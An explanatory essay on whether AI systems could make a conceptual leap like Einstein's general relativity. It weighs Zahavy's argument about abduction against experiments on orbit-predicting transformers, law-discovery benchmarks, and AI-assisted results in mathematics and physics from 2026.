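Nobody has put a strong model in Einstein's position, so the debate over whether one could do what he did rests on argument and indirect evidence. The best-known case against is Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump*, which ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists as a position paper. It concludes that large language models (LLMs) are "structurally incapable" of the step that matters most. Zahavy dated the paper 27 January 2026 and says in a note that it was prompted by Hassabis's remark that scientific invention is the highest form of creativity. Three weeks later, in India, Hassabis said that AI was a few years from passing the Einstein test.

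### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction and illustrated them with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white, it follows by deduction that any handful from it is white. Someone who draws many handfuls and finds only white beans can conclude by induction that the whole bag is white. Someone who finds white beans on the table beside the bag may guess, by abduction, that they came from it. Such a guess offers a cause for something that needs explaining, and it can be wrong. In science, the guess may be a new law.

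Zahavy argues that general relativity could not have come from induction, because Newton's theory had left almost no error to learn from. A neural network improves by reducing the error in its predictions. In a century Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun, and Newton's theory got the direction of its perihelion wrong by 43 arcseconds. A program rewarded for accuracy would gain next to nothing by correcting that error. Zahavy thinks that if it tried, it might well add a planet, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan, and leave the rest of physics unchanged.

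Zahavy is responding to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who holds that discovery is a kind of compression, the search for a shorter description of the data. General relativity is compact, but Zahavy argues that it looked simple only once it was finished, and that curved geometry at first made the description of gravity more complicated.

Deduction cannot explain the discovery either, because it starts from axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and cannot supply them. Zahavy still thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions available to Einstein in 1915. He lists seven requirements that Einstein had settled on by 1913, including the equivalence principle, agreement with Newton where gravity is weak, and the idea that the energy of a gravitational field is itself a source of gravity.

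Zahavy thinks current systems could in theory correct Einstein's mistake about weak fields by trying different subsets of the assumptions. Seven assumptions have only 128 subsets, so the search would be quick. But the mistaken assumption was not one of the seven. Einstein and Grossmann had made it inside a calculation, without listing it as something they might give up, so a system would first have to notice it.

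Zahavy traces one of these assumptions, the equivalence principle, to "manipulative abduction", the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for thinking by doing. Einstein did this in his imagination. He pictured what a person in a closed, accelerating box would feel and recognised it as the feeling of weight. Nobody had written this down for him to read. Einstein also said that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking.

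According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that language models can manage an easier kind of abduction, in which they pick the most likely explanation from a set of known ones, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he argues that they cannot invent a cause nobody has yet put into words, because they have only descriptions of weight and motion and no experience of either.

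Zahavy suggests interactive world models as a remedy, meaning networks that simulate an environment and let an agent act in it. In a video generator such as Google DeepMind's Veo, he says, an apple falls only because unsupported things usually fall in the videos the model learned from. Google DeepMind's Genie also responds to actions, and Zahavy hopes that a later system of this type will let an AI cut a simulated lift's cable and see what happens.

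### How well the argument holds up

Zahavy is right that the data gave little reason to replace Newton's theory. Einstein started instead from a contradiction between gravity that acts instantly at a distance and the new physics of fields, as Zahavy himself says. Zahavy thinks an AI that searched the scientific literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find this one, much as software finds a bug. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Michael Shalyt and colleagues at the Technion and MIT propose a system that treats contradictions as errors to reduce. It would adopt provisional axioms, work out their consequences, and revise the axioms whenever they clashed with one another or with observation. Such a system might stop at Nordström's theory, however, because that theory also removed the contradiction.

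The claim about bodily experience is harder to defend. In 1907 nobody had ridden in a rocket, and few people had survived a fall long enough to notice that they were weightless. Einstein had to work out what falling would be like from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which a language model could have learned from any physics textbook of the period. His recollection that he thought without words describes how his thinking seemed to him, which may not be how it worked.

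The blog post *LLMs Can’t Jump and They Shouldn’t Have To* says that Einstein worked at the Swiss Patent Office in Bern from 1902 to 1909, where he regularly read applications for synchronising distant clocks. The historian Peter Galison has argued that this work mattered for special relativity, whose central thought experiment concerns how two distant clocks can show the same time. The post uses the story to show that Einstein had good material to jump from. The story also counts against Zahavy, since patent applications consist of words and drawings, which a language model can read.

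The post accepts that language models cannot make this leap and argues that they do not need to. A model would search the literature for puzzles, a person would propose an explanation, and the model would then check it. This does not answer Hassabis's question, though it may be excellent advice for a laboratory, because a system that leaves the hardest step to a person lacks one of the capabilities he requires. The post compares the arrangement to chess, where teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, and acknowledges that the programs later caught up.

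World models might not supply the missing step either. Any video game with decent physics will show loose objects in an accelerating box dropping to the floor together, because Newton's laws already imply it. Einstein went further and assumed that the equivalence between acceleration and gravity holds for everything, including light. In a lift three metres wide that accelerates as fast as a stone falls, a ray of light drops by less than the width of a proton as it crosses, which is too little for any footage to show. A system would have to extend the principle far beyond anything in its simulator, and that would take reasoning more than sensation.

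"Structurally incapable" is a stronger conclusion than Zahavy's premises support, but that doesn't show that present models can make the jump. His claim is partly empirical, and several groups have tested models on smaller versions of the problem.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets, every week in half the systems and every six months in the others, which gave them 20 billion tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for unfamiliar solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

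A network can predict orbits this well without having learned anything about force. Johannes Kepler predicted them with ellipses, decades before Newton explained why the planets follow them. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that had already learned Newton's law should need very few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly.

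They next trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and looked for the law behind its answers. For this they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems:

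| Sample | Formula that fitted the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>m₂</sup>)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The search program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the program was not at fault. The orbit network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only for predicting positions.

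Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on records of games and then had them reconstruct the board. The networks often produced an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They had originally learned to predict only legal moves.

According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior member of the team, takes the orbit result to mean that AI cannot yet infer general laws from sparse data. 张 dates the experiment to July 2026 but describes the one published in 2025. The network had plenty of data, though, which makes its failure look worse. Keyon Vafa puts the conclusion more cautiously in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*. He says the team was asking whether AI has got from predictions to an understanding of the world "so far", not whether it can.

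A Stanford group soon got a similar network to do better. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, such a network has no information about which bins are neighbours, so bin 3,000 is no more like bin 3,001 than like bin 6,000. Vafa's network learned the layout of the bins only roughly, and a network that cannot measure distance is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

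Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened its memory to the last few positions. When the time step Δt is short, Newtonian mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²

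where a is the planet's acceleration. A network that sees only two positions cannot trace out a whole ellipse. It has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force, and Liu and colleagues found that networks with short memories did come to represent Newtonian forces.

A few simple changes fixed the failure, so it was not a basic limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues chose a short memory because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. A team that had never heard of Newton might have been satisfied with the network that fitted ellipses. Choosing a short memory was a fairly modest hint, though, because physicists assume in almost every theory that the immediate future depends on the immediate past.

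Neither network is much evidence about a language model that has read Riemann and Minkowski, but the experiment illustrates how little there was for Einstein to learn from data. Each of the 7,000 bins was about 2.1 million kilometres wide. The unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, moves its perihelion about 12,000 kilometres per century, so it would take more than 17,000 years to shift the perihelion by a single bin.

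### Laws that nobody has published

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) puts large language models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics and lets them choose what to measure. Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional world with gravity, and it returned a law in which the force weakens as 1/r instead of 1/r². It explained that this was the two-dimensional counterpart of Newton's law. Gravity weakens more slowly in two dimensions because the influence of a mass spreads over circles, whose circumference grows as r, instead of spheres, whose area grows as r².

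The answer came from a textbook, but no one had told the model which one to use. This is the kind of abduction a doctor uses in diagnosis, where the right explanation is already known and has to be picked out.

Models do much worse when the law they must find is not already published. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested fourteen models on real laws and on altered versions of them. Asked how the strength of gravity varies over the Earth's surface, GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula and only matched the best published result. Another task used the Beer–Lambert law, under which a liquid absorbs light in proportion to its concentration and to the distance the light travels through it. All fourteen models recovered the published form, but none found the full law that the testers had hidden in the data. The paper concludes that memorisation helps models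 with published forms but not with new structure. It also reports that a formula that predicts well is often not the right one, much as Vafa and colleagues found with their far smaller network.

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, a test of abduction, which here means inferring the hidden hypotheses that would explain some observed behaviour. The result is roughly what the title suggests, that LLMs can notice the behaviour but not infer what explains it.

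These results support a weaker version of Zahavy's claim. When the data point to a structure that is missing from the literature, present models tend to propose a published one instead. This would be a serious handicap in the Einstein test, because the nearest published theories of gravity in 1911 were Newton's and the attempts by Poincaré and Minkowski to repair it.

### An empty space in the table

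Shalyt and colleagues surveyed what AI has contributed to physics and sorted discoveries into categories. Category A covers new solutions and capabilities, such as AlphaFold's protein structures. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's. Category C covers new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity. AI has examples in A and B, but for C they print only a question mark.

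They attribute this to a lack of judgement about which new ideas are worth the effort, rather than a lack of creativity. They cite Move 37 and the year's results in mathematics as evidence that AI can make unexpected choices, and remark that "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space". Developing an idea can take years, as it did for Einstein, who worked on relativity for a decade. Good physicists have a feel for which ideas deserve that effort but seldom write it down, so a model has little to learn it from. Training may even steer models away from revolutionary ideas, because predicting the next word and pleasing human raters both favour what most people in a field already accept, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most of them.

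Shalyt and colleagues also see a trend away from category C. BACON, a program from the 1970s, looked for explicit equations in data. Recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make excellent predictions without giving an equation. They compare these systems to the Mayan astronomers, who predicted eclipses with no theory of gravity. They argue that failure can lead to a crisis for a theory, but when a predictor fails, researchers just train it more.

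Shalyt and colleagues say this trend reflects what people have chosen to build, so it is weak evidence about what AI could do. The question mark is weak evidence too, because tens of thousands of physicists make only a handful of category C discoveries in a generation, and AI systems have been doing research of any depth for only a year or two. Even if they were exactly as good as physicists, they would probably not have made such a discovery yet. Mathematics gives results faster, but Shalyt and colleagues were writing in July 2026, before most of the year's biggest mathematical results.

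### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems settled the following questions between May and December.

| Question | Who posed it | Answer | What AI produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 | False | A disproof that joined two fields of mathematics |
| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | False in three or more dimensions | A counterexample |
| Is quantum Yang–Mills theory well defined? | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | Yes, in four dimensions | A proof |
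| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | True | A proof, with a human mathematician |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Topologists, after related discoveries in the 1950s | False | Spaces that break the rule |

People had posed all of these questions, most of them decades earlier. An AI system that chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis would not have shown much taste, since mathematicians have called it the most important problem in their subject for over a century. It is less clear whether the answers contain new concepts, and this varies by case.

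Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and guessed that a suitably scaled square grid does about as well as possible. An internal OpenAI model showed that other arrangements do much better. According to 张, Mullainathan called this "a real conceptual advance", because the model did not search by brute force and introduced some small new abstractions. He added that it still combined ideas already in the literature, and did not produce a breakthrough from seemingly unrelated things as Einstein had. This is a fair description, though a good part of general relativity also combined ideas already in the literature.

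The Jacobian conjecture, proposed by Keller, says that whenever a polynomial rule changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial rule will undo it. For example, the rule that turns the point (x, y) into (x, y + x²) slides points upwards by different amounts without changing any areas, and a second rule, (x, y − x²), puts them back. In July Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported the result two days after its release.

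The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that nobody would be likely to find it by brute force. It was opaque at first, and Shalyt and colleagues describe how mathematicians then took it apart, explained it geometrically and generalised it. People therefore worked out the concept that made sense of what the AI had found. Einstein, by contrast, had the concept of gravity as geometry in 1912, three years before he had the right equations.

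The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to judge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. He released it on 20 November as roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, without a human-readable paper. Others have since cut it to about 76,000 lines, and readable explanations are beginning to appear. The proof is correct, but mathematicians may need some time to tell whether it contains a great new idea or an enormous number of small ones.

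The Yang–Mills result is the closest to physics. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954, and the modern account of the strong nuclear force grew out of it. Physicists had used the quantum version for decades without a proof that it made mathematical sense. OpenAI released a proof in October. Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a committee of outside experts had accepted it, but complained that it did not properly credit the human work it relied on. The AI had shown that an existing theory was mathematically sound. The equivalent for gravity would be to prove that Einstein's equations have sensible solutions, which mathematicians did long after he wrote them down.

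GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the newest result, dated 4 December, in which an internal OpenAI model constructed "exotic" four-dimensional spheres. These match the ordinary sphere if stretching and bending are allowed, but no smooth transformation turns one into the other. The concept was not new, since topologists had long known of exotic spheres in other dimensions, but nobody had known whether any existed in four.

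These results challenge Zahavy's argument somewhat. He says the jump to new assumptions is necessary in every field, and that in mathematics abstract objects may take the place of physical sensations. If so, a model that invents an abstraction to settle an 80-year-old question has made at least a small jump without a body. He could reasonably reply that none of the results changed the axioms of mathematics, so the models were still working within fixed rules, as AlphaGo did.

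The results are also better evidence about the Einstein test than about Hassabis's wider idea of creativity. He wants a system that can pose a question as good as Riemann's, and nothing in the table comes close. But in the test the examiner would pose the question, as Erdős and Keller did. The main difference between these results and the test is that a system doing mathematics can find out whether it is right, because Lean can check a proof and anyone can check a counterexample. A system working on gravity in 1911 could have checked its theory only against Mercury's orbit and its own judgement.

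### New theories of physics

AI contributed to several results in theoretical physics in 2026, and in each of them a physicist had chosen the problem. In February a group working with OpenAI's models published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It concerned a scattering amplitude, which gives the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. Physicists had assumed that this amplitude was always zero, and the group showed that it is not. A model found a simple general formula in a mass of complicated expressions. In a roundup of that month's research, Anthropic (2026) described the pattern as "humans identify the problem, models simplify and generalize", and called the nonzero amplitude itself the main result.

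In November Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, described progress on the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. Physicists would like to define the theory on a lattice, a grid of separate points in space and time. For decades they had been unable to, because the theory treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which is hard to reproduce on a grid. VentureBeat reports that Craig supplied the strategy and that GPT-6 Astra led the detailed work on the proof. Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

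Ten days later, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, published an 83-page proposal for combining general relativity with quantum mechanics in empty space. It is the nearest thing so far to a new theory of gravity from an AI. He had worked on it with Astra over some 400 million tokens, equivalent to about 3,000 books. The theory starts from light cones, the paths that light can take to and from a point in spacetime. It yields an approximate version of Einstein's equations and the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, a measure of how much information the black hole hides.

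Physicists are still arguing about the proposal. It leaves out matter, so it could not be a complete theory of gravity even if it is right. It is hard to tell how much of the central idea came from Chandrasekaran and how much from Astra. But the proposal is plainly an attempt at category C, and an AI system did a large share of the work.

Five days before it appeared, Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, had argued that no such result could settle anything. A proof can settle a question in mathematics, but a consistent theory of physics may describe some other universe. Farmer adds that explaining a known fact, as Einstein did with Mercury, should count for less than predicting a new one, as he did with starlight. This is right about how physicists come to accept a theory, but it does not show that an AI cannot invent one. Einstein had general relativity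 in November 1915, before the 1919 eclipse tested his prediction. Likewise, if an AI has already written the right theory of quantum gravity in somebody's chat, it has made the leap, even if nobody knows.

The Einstein test avoids that wait, but no model trained on modern text can take it. The evidence suggests that a system as strong as Astra could do much of Einstein's work after he had the metric tensor, when he was searching for equations that met conditions he had already set. Zahavy concedes roughly this, and the year's proofs make it more likely. It is much less certain that such a system would have come up with the idea of describing gravity as geometry, because models defaulted to familiar forms in the tests with altered laws.

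There is even less evidence on whether AI can choose its own questions, partly because of how people use these systems. When Altman asked Deutsch what would change his mind, Altman imagined a GPT-8 that had chosen quantum gravity on its own and could explain why. Chandrasekaran, a specialist in gravity, had no reason to let Astra choose a different subject.
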